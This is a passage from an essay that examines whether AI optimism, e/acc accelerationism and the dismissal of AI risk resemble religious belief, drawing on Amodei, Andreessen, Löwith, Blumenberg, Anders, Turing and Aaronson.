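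The promise to end want fits the salvation story less well. Musk's forecast fits completely, because an economy without money presumably has no need to ration anything, but Altman's "better stuff" only describes richer consumers. The optimists also disagree about work. Andreessen denies that AI will cause job losses, Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, and Amodei thinks the present economic system will eventually stop making sense. Amodei suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of the answer. He also says of poor countries that "It won't be a perfect world" and that they will not fully catch up, at least in the first few years.

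All of them except Andreessen expect the change soon. Musk names a year, while Amodei gives a period that starts when powerful AI arrives. Altman, unusually, thinks the change has begun. In July 2026 he said that for the first time in more than a decade he was thinking about what comes after superintelligent AI, according to Fortune. His view resembles what Hughes calls amillennialism, except that Altman expects much more to follow.

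A chosen group can be the people who bring about the new age or the people who get to enjoy it. Andreessen wants companies, scientists and governments to bring it about by driving "American and Western AI to absolute global dominance", and he sums up the contest with China as "We win, they lose" (Guzman 2023). Altman describes OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else. Amodei is put off by how many people who warn about AI, and leaders of AI companies too, talk as if it were their mission to bring about the new world "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", and he calls it dangerous to see practical goals in religious terms.

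Amodei ends his 2024 essay by calling his vision "a thing of transcendent beauty" in which "we" may play "some small role". Continuations' *Machina Deus* reads "transcendent" as religious and remarks that the small role amounts to creating AI gods. Disowning religious language does not clear Amodei of the charge, since people can sound like prophets without meaning to. But two words at the end of a very long essay are evidence only about wording, which is the weakest kind. His plan for a coalition of democracies is better evidence. The coalition would seek a lead in AI, use it for military superiority, and offer the benefits to countries that join. This gives a few states a special role in history, which Hughes might call messianism, but one can also read it as an ordinary alliance motivated by fear of what dictatorships would do with the same technology.

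None of these four men limits the benefits to a chosen few. In Moravec's scenario, machines eat the people who stay behind, whereas Andreessen, Amodei and Altman all describe gains that should reach everybody eventually. Their accounts also lack a day of judgement. The closest thing Epstein finds to an AI hell is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from the rationalist forum LessWrong in which a future benevolent AI tortures those who failed to help create it. Yudkowsky, who ran the forum, banned discussion of it. The idea did not come from the executives, and it would undermine their promise.

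### Counting the promises

Epstein and Kahn chose their own examples. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to search more systematically for the doctrine, his term for an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. One of its four components is the "Cult of Technology", a quasi-religious confidence in what technology can do.

He drew up a list of 19 people with power over AI, mostly heads of AI companies and partners in the venture capital firms that fund them. He found 32 articles, blog posts and book chapters that they had published since 2017, and kept two by each of the seven who had written most on the subject. He then labelled individual sentences. "Technology will usher in an era of prosperity for all mankind", for example, counts both as a utopian future and as a claim that technology drives progress. He adjusted the counts for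 length, gave central ideas and forceful replies a weight of two and the rest a weight of one, and computed two scores for each text:

adherence = favourable − critical

balance = smaller of the two ÷ (favourable + critical)

In his example, a text with 10 favourable points and 5 critical ones has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33. A balance of 0 means the text is entirely one-sided, and 0.5 means it gives both sides equal weight.

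The average text was moderately favourable and rather one-sided, but the texts varied widely. The two most common ideas were a utopian future and technology as the engine of progress, and ten of the 14 texts contained both. In 13 texts, the writer acknowledged some risk and then responded in a way that favoured technology, such as by proposing a technical fix. In the other, the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen acknowledged no concerns. "Why AI Will Save the World" was also an extreme case of one-sided advocacy. Pérez-Urbina classed *Machines of Loving Grace* as "Benign Techno-Optimism" because Amodei combines utopian hopes with non-technical remedies and explicitly challenges the idea that technology makes progress inevitable. Five of the seven writers were more favourable in their later text than in their earlier one.

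Promising a paradise and calling it inevitable does resemble religion in content, and the study shows that such writing is common among the people with most influence over AI. It shows less about whether they think like believers, and Pérez-Urbina leaves the quasi-religious nature of the writing for later research. He collected his sample in March 2025, before *The Gentle Singularity* came out, and he excluded short posts and most spoken material, so Musk does not appear. He warns that two texts by one person may differ because they had different audiences, and that the scores are rough guides which do not measure anyone's beliefs. The labels also rest on one reader's judgement.

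The adherence score is a poor test of dogmatism. A writer earns one favourable point for answering a worry with a counterargument, two for proposing a technical remedy, and none for ignoring the worry. An optimist who gives reasons can therefore score as more doctrinaire than one who says nothing, although giving reasons distinguishes an argument from a creed. Dismissing a worry without argument does earn two points, but the score adds these to the points for reasoned answers.

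Financial interest is also a simpler explanation for this style than faith. The New Republic complains of the "religious bromides" that Amodei and Altman use about their companies, and describes both men as executives with a financial interest in the rules they want. Someone selling a product has a reason to make big promises about it whether or not he believes them. Readers should discount his claims for that reason, and they can do so without deciding whether he is religious.

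### A church for an artificial god

One AI optimist, Anthony Levandowski, founded a religion. An engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google, he set up a church called Way of the Future and registered it with the American tax authorities. Its stated purpose was "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Epstein reports that in 2017 Levandowski told *Wired* that the coming AI would not be a god of thunder and storms. But if it were a billion times more intelligent than any person, he asked, "what else are you going to call it?" He closed the church in 2021 and gave its remaining funds, a little over $172,000, to the legal defence fund of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation. The church's funds had barely changed since 2017, so it can hardly have received many donations. In November 2023 he announced that he was reviving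 it, and claimed that a "couple thousand people" were joining him.

Epstein treats the church as one example of how people in technology keep reinventing religion because they fear death and want to control what they cannot. He may be right about the motive, but Levandowski's church is poor evidence for it. By the founder's own count it had a few thousand followers, far fewer than the people who expect great things from AI, and some observers wondered whether it was a joke or a way to avoid tax. Showing that the abundance view is a religion would require evidence about people who hold it but don't belong to a church. Levandowski's question to *Wired* is more useful, because in it he proposed calling something a god on the grounds that it is very intelligent. An atheist could agree with all his forecasts without calling the machine a god.

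### Why an optimist may object

An optimist can grant most of these likenesses and still say that they miss the point, because Amodei says how fast he expects biology to progress and what could slow it, which a preacher promising heaven cannot do. He expects more and better researchers to raise the rate of major discoveries from about one a year to at least ten, and he names obstacles such as slow experiments, missing data and the complexity of living things. A reader who doubts him can say which of these claims is wrong, and can test the forecast before the cures arrive. If powerful AI had been at work for several years and biologists were still making about one such discovery a year, the forecast would be in serious doubt, even though it would be too early to know whether people could live to 150.

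Amodei's figure of a 95 percent cut in cancer deaths can be checked this way. He argues that medicine is on course to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI, because death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year. At that pace the death rate would fall by 64 percent in 50 years and 87 percent in 100, so "most" is fair. But a 95 percent cut would take nearly 150 years, longer than the century of progress he proposes to compress. The trend alone therefore doesn't support his figure, which depends on treatments that reduce deaths faster. He names some candidates, such as drugs that catch cancer in its earliest stages, so the figure is not absurd.

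Amodei's forecast about lifespan is weaker. He reasons that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, so another century of progress might double it again. *The Personal Implications of AGI Realism*, a LessWrong essay that otherwise expects AI to transform health, objects that this merely extrapolates from past gains. The objection is strong because those gains came mostly from preventing child deaths, which need not lengthen the maximum lifespan. Amodei admits the difference and says he is relying on the overall trend anyway. He also cites more relevant evidence, drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent. In a footnote he concedes that even if researchers did double the human lifespan within his five to ten years, they might not know it by then, so the prediction closest to a promise of heaven is also the hardest to check by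 its deadline.

Another difficulty is that the predicted period starts only when powerful AI arrives, so a defender could answer any disappointment by saying that it has not arrived yet, which is one of the escapes Barkun described. Amodei limits this by listing the abilities that powerful AI must have. Outsiders can observe a system's abilities, though they will probably disagree about whether it has the ones on the list.

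A forecast needs a stated mechanism as well as a claim that could turn out false. A preacher who names the day of the Last Judgement has made a checkable prediction, and so has Musk, whose date of 2036 is clearer than anything in Amodei. But Musk's sentence gives no reason that anyone could examine before then. A stated mechanism lets people find errors early and makes clear what should change the forecaster's mind. An essay cannot show in advance whether he will change it, because that depends on his conduct.

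By this standard, the defence holds for Amodei's chapter on biology and mostly holds for his chapter on the mind, which borrows the same reasoning. It does not hold for his chapters on poverty and government, and he hardly claims that it does, since he calls his ideas for improving democracy "somewhat vague" and possibly "unrealistically utopian". It holds for part of Altman's case. His feedback loop is a mechanism, and researchers can measure how much AI speeds up the building of better AI. But his forecast of "novel insights" in 2026 is loose enough for admirers and critics to disagree about whether it came true, and his forecast that capable robots "may" arrive in 2027 can hardly fail. Economists can test Andreessen's claims about jobs and productivity against ordinary statistics. His larger promise, that AI can improve everything people care about, has no date or rate, and a bad decade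 would not refute it.

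## Faith in progress as a form of providence

Musk's date of 2036 and Amodei's figures for cancer are predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Some accelerationists go further and believe that history is already heading for a good outcome because of how markets, evolution or the physical universe work. Treating a good outcome as guaranteed comes much closer to providence, the belief that a power or law guides history to a good end.

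Belief in providence holds that history has a direction and that this direction is good. The British philosopher Nick Land, whose theories the e/acc movement drew on, accepts the first claim without the second. In *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, he describes a process that has no purpose except to grow and writes that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." The physicist David Deutsch is an optimist who rejects the claim about direction. He says people have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open and they are responsible for it. Someone who agrees with Deutsch can hope for everything in the abundance view without thinking that anything guarantees it.

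People who believe progress is guaranteed can easily explain away bad news. Someone who thinks the universe favours intelligence can treat a bad decade as only a delay. Amodei, by contrast, has to change his mind or say what got in the way if biology does not speed up.

### The will of the universe

A few people posting under pseudonyms started e/acc on Twitter at the end of May 2022. One of them boasted of having "invented a new philosophy with the boys", according to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, which reproduces the founding post. The third point in the post's numbered list is about "technocapital", the combined force of technology and markets, and reads "This force cannot be stopped." The ninth point is "HUMANS HAVE AGENCY RIGHT NOW."

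These points are consistent if people can steer or hurry a process that they cannot stop. The last point fits this reading. It defines e/acc as an effort to maximise the probability of a "technocapital singularity", the limit towards which the founders think technology and markets are accelerating, and there would be no need to raise that probability if the singularity were certain. The writer also warns that advancing technology makes it easier to extinguish all conscious life. The founding post therefore makes a strong claim about the direction of the process but gives no assurance that the end will be good.

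That assurance came in July, when two of the founders, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Forbes later revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a former Google engineer. He and Bayeslord start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation", that matter rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. In their account, evolution is a special case of this process, because living things capture and use more energy by copying themselves, and intelligence is a faster version of the same adaptation. They describe companies and states as larger organisms made up of intelligent ones, and capitalism as another form of intelligence, because it moves resources to whichever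 of these organisms are most useful. They say the purpose of e/acc is to recognise this process and speed it up, which they call following the "will of the universe".

The physics they cite is real, but it supports much less than this. They appeal to the work of Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, and Crooks's result can be written roughly as

probability of a process ÷ probability of its reverse = e^(D ÷ kT)

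where D is the energy that the process wastes as heat, T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. A process that wastes ten units of kT is about 22,000 times as likely as the same process running backwards, which helps to explain why broken eggs do not reassemble. But the equation compares a process only with its own reverse. It does not rank all the futures open to a planet by how much energy they use. Even if it did, a forest fire turns free energy into entropy very quickly, and a nuclear war would do it faster still. England's idea goes beyond this equation, but a tendency of matter to adapt to a source of energy is a long way from a forecast about companies and states.

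Verdon and Bayeslord also use the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. If half of a population grows by 1 percent a year and half by 3 percent, the average growth rate climbs as the faster half becomes the majority. If everyone grows by 2 percent, the average stays the same. They infer that society should keep as much variety as it can, and that heavy regulation slows progress by suppressing it. This is a reasonable argument for letting companies compete. But fitness here means only success at multiplying, which cancer cells also have. Selection also works by some members dying and others replacing them, so it cannot correct a mistake that kills everybody.

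The argument so far concerns only direction. The claim about value comes in a reply to people who worry that the future will belong to "zombies", machines that are highly intelligent but feel nothing. Verdon and Bayeslord say this worry is unnecessary because zombies would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious minds. They suppose, without offering evidence, that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale. Much of the doctrine depends on this supposition, because it implies that whatever wins the competition will be conscious and therefore, in their view, worth having. This makes e/acc an unusual belief in providence, in which the good end need not include any humans, since its founders have "no particular allegiance" to biological life.

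A contributor to an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, objects that a thing isn't good just because the universe does it. According to the contributor, accelerationists answer that it is pointless to fight the universe because you will lose, which doesn't show that what the universe does is good. A reader who commented under Verdon and Bayeslord's essay makes the same objection with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that the nutrients in her body should go back to the soil. The doctor spends the appointment explaining the chemistry, but even if he is right about all of it, that doesn't justify leaving her untreated.

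Verdon and Bayeslord also argue that society is too chaotic for governments to control, since no model simple enough for people to understand could predict the effect of a new rule. They conclude that society should be free to adapt by itself. But the same chaos should also prevent engineers from predicting that unregulated technology will end well. Verdon and Bayeslord could reply that they are predicting an overall trend, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Physicists can do this because they have measured many gases, whereas we have no comparable observations of civilisations building superintelligence.

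### Is e/acc serious?

Verdon and Bayeslord write that e/acc is about "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". Farrell notes in *The Singularity is Nigh!* (first published in *The Economist* in December 2023) that e/acc describes itself as a "meta-religion". Such phrases prove little, though critics quote them as admissions of religious faith. Verdon has also called the movement "a memetic optimism virus" and "not a cult", and he admits that his first announcement was something of a joke. People also say they have faith in a surgeon, meaning only that they trust her. The zombie argument is better evidence than these phrases, because its proponents present it as a reason for other people to stop worrying.

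*Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account of the movement in The New Atlantis, contains counterevidence. Both founders have said repeatedly that they support efforts to align AI with human welfare. Bayeslord called reliability engineering "valuable work" and demanded that people stop claiming e/acc opposes it. Someone who trusted the universe completely would see no need for such work. The founders' behaviour therefore seems more sensible than their metaphysics, as is often true of religious people.

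The same article borrows a distinction from the investor Peter Thiel. A *definite optimist* has a particular future in mind and works to build it, while an *indefinite optimist* thinks the future will be better but doesn't know how. Thiel complained in 2014 that Silicon Valley had become indefinite. The New Atlantis presents e/acc as part of a return to definite goals, with people making concrete plans for new technology. This may be true of many people who put "e/acc" after their names, but the July essay is indefinitely optimistic on principle. It argues that concrete plans for society are bound to fail and that the market will find the best use for each invention. One anonymous poster quoted in The New Atlantis tells readers to build something hard for the people who come next, and promises that "Existence will take care of the rest."

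### Andreessen's good news

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) is religious in style. Andreessen says he is "here to bring the good news", which is what "gospel" means. He ends with a list of "Patron Saints", given "in lieu of detailed endnotes and citations", which begins with Verdon's pseudonym and includes John Galt, the hero of an Ayn Rand novel. He promises that anyone who reads these people will become a techno-optimist too. Farrell calls the manifesto "a Nicene creed for the cult of progress", after the statement of belief that Christians have recited since the fourth century. Andreessen seems to be enjoying himself, and he praises markets for occupying people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions".

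Farrell compares Andreessen to Henri de Saint-Simon, a French utopian who proposed a religion of progress two centuries ago. Isaac Newton was to be its chief saint, and a 21-member "Council of Newton" would direct the sciences on behalf of humanity. The economist Friedrich Hayek later enjoyed describing how Saint-Simon's followers split into feuding sects. The comparison fits Andreessen's saints and his worship of progress, but he has no equivalent of the council. Hayek is one of his saints, and the manifesto repeats Hayek's argument that no central body can know enough to run an economy. Andreessen trusts the market, rather than a chosen few, to guide progress.

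Some of Andreessen's statements imply a belief in providence, and others count against it. He writes that the "techno-capital machine" of markets and invention "never ends, but instead spirals continuously upward", and he believes that technology can solve every material problem, including those it creates. But he also says that he and his allies "are not Utopians", that change happens only at the margin, and that people should test ideas empirically. He quotes Deutsch on the open future with approval. He also complains that his opponents have already stopped progress once. In 1973 President Nixon called for a thousand nuclear power plants by the year 2000, and the country did not build them. This complaint implies that the good outcome is not guaranteed, since people can prevent it.

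These passages are consistent if progress is certain only as long as nobody gets in its way. Andreessen defines accelerationism as deliberately propelling technology "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns", which is Kurzweil's claim that each advance speeds up the next. This makes the law depend on human effort, which is odd for a law. Wessinger's progressive millennialists similarly believed that human effort helps carry out a plan already under way. The condition also makes anyone who slows progress responsible for the resulting loss. Andreessen calls preventing an AI that would have saved lives "a form of murder".

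A conditional guarantee is difficult to refute, because any bad outcome can be blamed on obstruction and any lasting problem on too little technology. Andreessen supports his claim with six problems that he thinks technology has solved: starvation, darkness, cold, heat, isolation and pandemics. Electric light is a good example of such a solution. But he treats pandemics as a past problem, writing that "we had a problem of pandemics, so we invented vaccines", and later in the same manifesto lists them among the common causes of death that AI could fix. He also thinks the Internet solved isolation, while The New Atlantis reports that people came to blame the technology industry for a crisis of loneliness.

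Andreessen's confidence that people will keep their jobs has a better basis. He relies on comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying some things from others. He says this "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". The principle shows that people can gain from trading with machines, but not how much they will earn. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for ten cents, no employer will pay that person more than ten cents for it, unless there are too few machines to do all the work. Andreessen could argue that there will be too few, or that new kinds of work will appear, as they have before. Economists can check these predictions, but neither is guaranteed to come true.

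Andreessen credits Land with the term "techno-capital machine" but reverses Land's view of it. Land sees humanity as a temporary host, while Andreessen writes that the machine "works for us". Andreessen has an economic reason for this, since falling prices benefit everyone who buys things. Land's view also has some economic basis, because what makes a firm grow need not be good for people. Neither of them can show that he is right by describing how fast the machine runs.

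Other critics find the same belief in inevitability well beyond this small circle. The Consilience Project describes an ideology of "technocapitalism", driven by a "fervent belief in inevitable progress", which has attracted trillions of dollars over two decades. The project replies that more technology has not always solved the problems that technology created, and that society will have to impose some direction. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* describes e/acc as putting human dignity below a technological imperative "framed as inevitable". The slogan it quotes, "accelerate or die", is closer to a threat than a guarantee, since it allows that people might choose not to accelerate. Andreessen's firm has not dropped the manifesto. Horowitz and Andreessen reposted their 2023 conversation about it on January 1, 2026.

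### Did progress come from Christianity?

In 1949 the German philosopher Löwith argued that the idea of progress descends from Christianity. In his view, Christians had expected history to lead to salvation, and modern people kept that expectation after they dropped God. According to Moynihan, who sets out the dispute, the charge was serious because modern thinkers claimed to rely on reason alone, and that claim would be false if their central idea was a religious one in disguise. This kind of argument tries to discredit an idea by showing that people first adopted it for reasons other than evidence.

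Blumenberg answered in 1964 that Löwith had the history wrong. As centuries passed without the apocalypse, he argued, people stopped thinking that every event happened on God's schedule and began to see themselves as making their own history. Their accumulated discoveries and inventions gave that history a direction, so progress was a new idea with its own evidence. But Christianity had taught people to expect an answer to the question of what history is for, and when it could no longer give a convincing one, they wanted one from progress instead. Blumenberg calls this *reoccupation*. People used progress to fill the position Christianity had left vacant, then stretched it into theories about the final goal of history that it could not support. He blames Christianity for raising the expectation more than he blames progress for failing to meet it.

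If Löwith is right, an AI optimist who thinks that history naturally improves holds a belief with religious origins. This should embarrass anyone who prides himself on having no such beliefs, but it wouldn't show that AI will fail to cure cancer. Chemistry developed partly from alchemy and is no less reliable for it. Löwith's argument is strongest against a belief with no other support, because its origins are then the best explanation of why people hold it. The belief that whatever wins in evolution will be worth having seems to lack other support, whereas Amodei supports his optimism with an argument from the rate of biological discovery.

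Blumenberg's account is more useful because it can separate the parts of a single person's optimism. Expecting AI to speed up medicine continues the legitimate idea that people learn and build on what they have learned. Saying that technological growth fulfils the will of the universe fills the vacant position. The test is whether a claim is about what will happen or about what everything is for. By this test, most of *Machines of Loving Grace* is about progress, and much of Verdon and Bayeslord's essay is about providence. The manifesto contains both, sometimes within one section.

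Moynihan finds the accelerationists' whole scheme already present in the work of Teilhard de Chardin, the Jesuit who foresaw the Omega Point. As a stretcher-bearer in the First World War, Teilhard looked at the moon over the trenches and thought of a dead, whitened earth. He became convinced that intelligence would escape this fate by leaving the human body behind, and later wrote that its triumph required the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". Moynihan says that modern accelerationists replace spiritual perfection with thermodynamics and keep the rest. The similarity to e/acc is striking, and includes both the cooling universe and the mind's move to a new vessel. It does not prove that e/acc descends from Teilhard, since Verdon and Bayeslord cite England and Fisher, and people who think about entropy and intelligence might reach the same ideas without having read him.

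Moynihan applies the criticism to some people who worry about AI as well as to accelerationists. He thinks they expect a properly aligned machine to answer every question and end all disagreement, much as Christians once expected a thousand years of happy rest. He also suspects that he overreached in the same way at the end of his book on the history of the idea of extinction. This supports Blumenberg, since a careful historian who knew the temptation well apparently gave in to it anyway.

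### Kingdom without apocalypse

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who fled the Nazis in 1933 and spent much of his later life writing about nuclear weapons, thought faith in progress was dangerous as well as mistaken. His *Apocalypse without Kingdom*, which appeared in English in 2019, starts from a point Hughes also made, that religious apocalypses normally lead to something better, which Anders calls the kingdom. A nuclear war would be an *apocalypse without kingdom*, an end with nothing after it. He thought hardly anyone had faced this idea before, apart from scientists who speculated about the heat death of the universe.

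Anders thought the most serious obstacle to understanding nuclear danger was the belief that the world improves inevitably, which he called the *kingdom without apocalypse*. According to this belief, the present always contains the seeds of something better, so the good future has already begun and no disaster need come first. People had once believed that the kingdom could come only through disaster. When they came to believe it was arriving by itself, they had no place for disaster in their thinking. Anders did not think revolutionaries were much better prepared. Communists still expected an apocalypse, the revolution, but they expected the classless society to follow it. Even the nihilists who wanted to destroy God and morality assumed the world would still exist.

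His terms fit AI easily. Extinction by AI would be an apocalypse without a kingdom. The e/acc essay describes a kingdom without an apocalypse. So does Andreessen, who writes that he believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse" but expects intelligence and energy to grow without limit.

Anders claims that believers in progress cannot see a catastrophe coming, but supports this psychological claim only with the history of ideas. Altman, Vinge and the founding post of e/acc are obvious counterexamples, since all three combine great hopes with warnings of disaster. The claim is more plausible if it applies only to people who think progress is guaranteed, because they have to rule out disaster in advance or treat it as a stage on the way. People who think progress is only likely can accept a risk of disaster without contradicting themselves.

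Anders was an unbeliever, but he saw that his own position resembled a religious one. The first Christians expected the end soon, and when it did not come, their leaders had to explain why the delay did not disprove the prophecy. He thought that people who warned of nuclear war had the same task, because they had to keep the public from mistaking "not yet" for "never". A hostile reader will recognise this as one of Barkun's three ways in which apocalyptic beliefs survive failure, or something very near it.

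Anders answered that the old prophets had been wrong about the danger and that his generation was not. Before 1945 nobody could end the world, so talk of its end was a metaphor, however sincerely people meant it. Since then people have had the means, and they would be directly responsible for the result. This is a good answer to the charge that he was repeating the Bible, because anyone can verify that the bombs exist. But it supports only the claim that a catastrophe is possible. If Anders had said that nuclear war was probable within ten years, each quiet decade would have counted against him. An advocate of the catastrophe view is in a weaker position, because superintelligent AI does not exist yet and its danger is still partly a matter of theory. But she too can say that the delay is weak evidence against her, since the fact that AI has not killed everyone shows very little about machines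 that nobody has built.

### What optimism does for optimists

Religion comforts people, and faith in progress may too. Some of its defenders nearly say so. The investor Joe Lonsdale, introducing an interview with Verdon, argued that the inspiring science fiction of fifty years ago helped bring about the space and digital ages, because societies tend to work towards the stories they tell themselves. He calls e/acc the "antidote" to the gloomier stories that followed, and adds that it is compatible with religion. If he is right, optimism is worth having for its effects, and that is a sensible reason to make cheerful films. But those effects are not a reason to think a cheerful forecast is true, and they give people a motive to believe a forecast they cannot support.

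The New Atlantis describes where this motive may have come from. In the 2010s the public turned against the technology industry, and politicians blamed it for the result of the 2016 American election. Many people who had thought they were improving the world lost their sense of identity and began searching for meaning. Some turned to ethics, some to right-wing politics and some to the study of progress. e/acc later offered courage to people who felt their industry had grown timid. This is one sympathetic writer's account, not based on a survey, but it describes fairly well what critics mean when they say that a belief functions as a religion.

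It would take an experiment to show that the comfort produces the belief. A psychologist could remind half of the participants of something frightening that they cannot control, then ask everyone how confident they are that AI will go well. If the frightened half were more hopeful, fear would be part of the reason. Psychologists have studied how threat and stress affect belief in science and in progress, but they did not measure optimism about AI, and many people who trust science are frightened of AI. Even a clear result would explain only some people's confidence, since others might have become confident by reading about AI's work on protein folding.

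### When most technologies turned out well

The hardest case for the comparison with religion is a person who belongs to no movement, has never heard of dissipative adaptation, and expects AI to go well because most earlier technologies did. People predicted disaster from many inventions and were usually wrong. This person's reasoning looks like ordinary *induction*, the inference from observed cases to the next one, which is also how people come to trust bridges.

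Induction gives her some support. Suppose she lists 50 major technologies, none of which wiped out humanity. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for someone who knows nothing except the record, puts the chance that the next one will do so at 1 in 52, or about 2 percent. That is well below Hubinger's figure of more than ten percent for AI, but a 2 percent chance of killing everyone would still justify a great deal of caution. So the record is a reason for her to be more hopeful than Hubinger, but it doesn't support Andreessen's confidence that technology can solve any problem that technology creates.

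The estimate also assumes that AI is typical of the technologies on the list. On the ordinary-technology view it is, so Farrell could consistently use the argument. Musk can hardly use it, because he expects AI to make money worthless, which no technology on the list has done. The more an optimist expects from AI, the weaker the history of railways and vaccines is as evidence about it. Andreessen uses this record to reassure his readers, but he also describes AI as a "universal problem solver", which would make it unlike anything in the record.

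A more awkward difficulty is that if an earlier invention had killed everyone, no one would be left to make the list. If each of 20 inventions had carried a 5 percent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all of them would be about 36 percent, and the survivors would see a perfect record. Philosophers disagree about how much people may infer from their own survival. But near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, and smaller disasters do leave survivors, so the optimist would do better to count those.

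Someone who is optimistic about AI because earlier technologies turned out well should also ask why they did. Sometimes it was because people listened to a warning. In the 1970s chemists found that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase the gases out. If she concludes from cases like refrigerators that she can ignore warnings about AI, she is relying on a record that other people's worry helped to produce. Marc Andreessen thinks excessive caution about nuclear power did great harm. He may be right, but then caution has sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, so she still has to look at the particular danger.

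The optimist's induction becomes faith in providence when she stops letting cases count against it. We can test for this by asking what she would expect to see if she were wrong. If she says she would expect more serious accidents as the systems grew more capable, and would worry if these became common, she is still reasoning from evidence, even if she is too hopeful. But if she treats every accident as a problem that the next invention will solve, nothing could change her mind, and the 50 technologies on her list are no longer the reason for her belief.

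## Dismissal of AI risk as a form of denial

Some people who dismiss AI risk aren't very optimistic about AI either. They think the danger is nonsense, but they don't trust the universe or the market to produce a good outcome. Their opponents sometimes accuse them of denying a danger they can't bear to face, which is also a common complaint about religious believers. This may be true of some of them, but people dismiss the risk for very different reasons.

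### Three ways to reject the danger

A person may think that AI will stay too weak to threaten anyone. *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, a talk Aaronson gave in 2024 while working on AI safety at OpenAI, describes a future in which progress fizzles out. Later language models would seem like better versions of GPT-4, and nobody would turn them into stable agents that pursue goals in the world. Aaronson thought that even these models might change the economy as much as the internet did. The view that AI will stay weak has become harder to defend, because companies now run many agents that act on their own.

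Another person may think that AI will become extremely powerful without harming us. Aaronson takes this possibility seriously too. Machines might surpass us as far as we surpass chimpanzees and still never treat us as we have treated chimpanzees, either because systems trained by present methods have no such tendency or because engineers will have learned to prevent it. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won’t Kill Us*, the philosopher Dan Williams told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that he expects a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, in much less time. He also thinks nobody can be very confident about how it will unfold.

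A third person may think the question is not worth asking. A reader took roughly this position in the comments under Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella* (2024). He wrote that it is useless to consider how to deal with human-level AI before anyone has built it, and that people who warn of doom are offering something close to "religious terror". Aaronson had already told him that anyone who had thought about a proposed AI safety law and opposed it should argue against it as much as they liked. But he dismissed people who call AI safety "a pure hysteria" as "not worth taking seriously" if they are not troubled that dozens of leading AI scientists disagree.

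Dismissal here means claiming that the question of AI risk isn't worth asking, without engaging with the arguments for the risk. In practice, people slide between this position and others. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, argues that we may already have something like human-level general AI. He won't rule out extinction, but he thinks it about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow, which is a judgement of probability that he could defend. He then calls it "a made-up risk" that exists mainly because of science fiction and the entertainment industry. This is the resemblance critique applied to Hollywood instead of religion. It may explain why many people find the danger easy to imagine, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

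### Souls and heads in the sand

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) expected both religious and emotional resistance to his view that machines might one day think. One form of it, which he called the "theological objection", holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but not to animals or machines.

Turing rejected this objection entirely but answered it in theological terms. He thought it limited God's power, since God could surely give an elephant a soul if he saw fit, presumably along with a better brain. God could do the same for a machine, and its engineers would be usurping his role no more than parents do when they have children. Turing added that theological arguments did not impress him much, and recalled that people in Galileo's time had quoted the Bible against Copernicus.

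Most later writers have agreed with Turing that the theological objection is weak, though the paper *God, souls, and Turing* defends it and argues that it is stronger than he thought. Either way, a critic reveals nothing by calling a view religious when the person who holds it openly believes in souls. The comparison to religion is more interesting when it concerns someone who doesn't believe in souls but is certain that people have some essence no machine could ever have. She may have kept the conclusion of the theological objection after giving up its premise, much as Löwith thought modern people had kept the Christian view of history. But she may instead have a secular reason, such as a theory that consciousness depends on living cells.

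Turing called one form of denial the "heads in the sand" objection, which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be dreadful, so "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." He said that few people put it so openly but that it affects most of us who think about it. He thought we like to believe that humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and he connected this feeling with the popularity of the theological objection. He expected it to be probably strong in intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others do. He did not try to refute the objection and suggested consolation instead, perhaps in "the transmigration of souls".

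Turing's account is the best evidence that dismissal can work as a religion does, because it describes a belief held for comfort. It fits extinction even better than thinking machines, since the thought of everyone dying is worse than the thought of losing our superiority. Anders made the related claim that believers in progress could not see a catastrophe coming. However, Turing supports his account only with his own impression of people, and people can have a motive for denial without giving in to it. For example, many people who would hate to die of cancer still get tested for it.

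### "Justa" next-token predictor

Aaronson criticizes a habit of speech that he calls "the religion of Justaism". People say that GPT is "justa" next-token predictor (a program that repeatedly guesses the next fragment of text), "justa" gigantic autocomplete, or "justa" stochastic parrot, which repeats patterns in language without understanding them. They then conclude that AI taking over from humanity is "justa" science-fiction fantasy, or perhaps a cynical way to distract people from the harm AI does now.

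Aaronson objects that this confuses two questions. Whether AI will outperform people at every task, take over civilisation or threaten human existence is a question about what will happen. Whether AI will ever truly think, or only appear to, is a philosophical question. He points out that someone could answer yes to all of the first and no to the second, or the reverse. When a visitor to his blog insisted that GPT only seems to learn and judge, Aaronson replied that it would then "only seem-to-change" civilisation.

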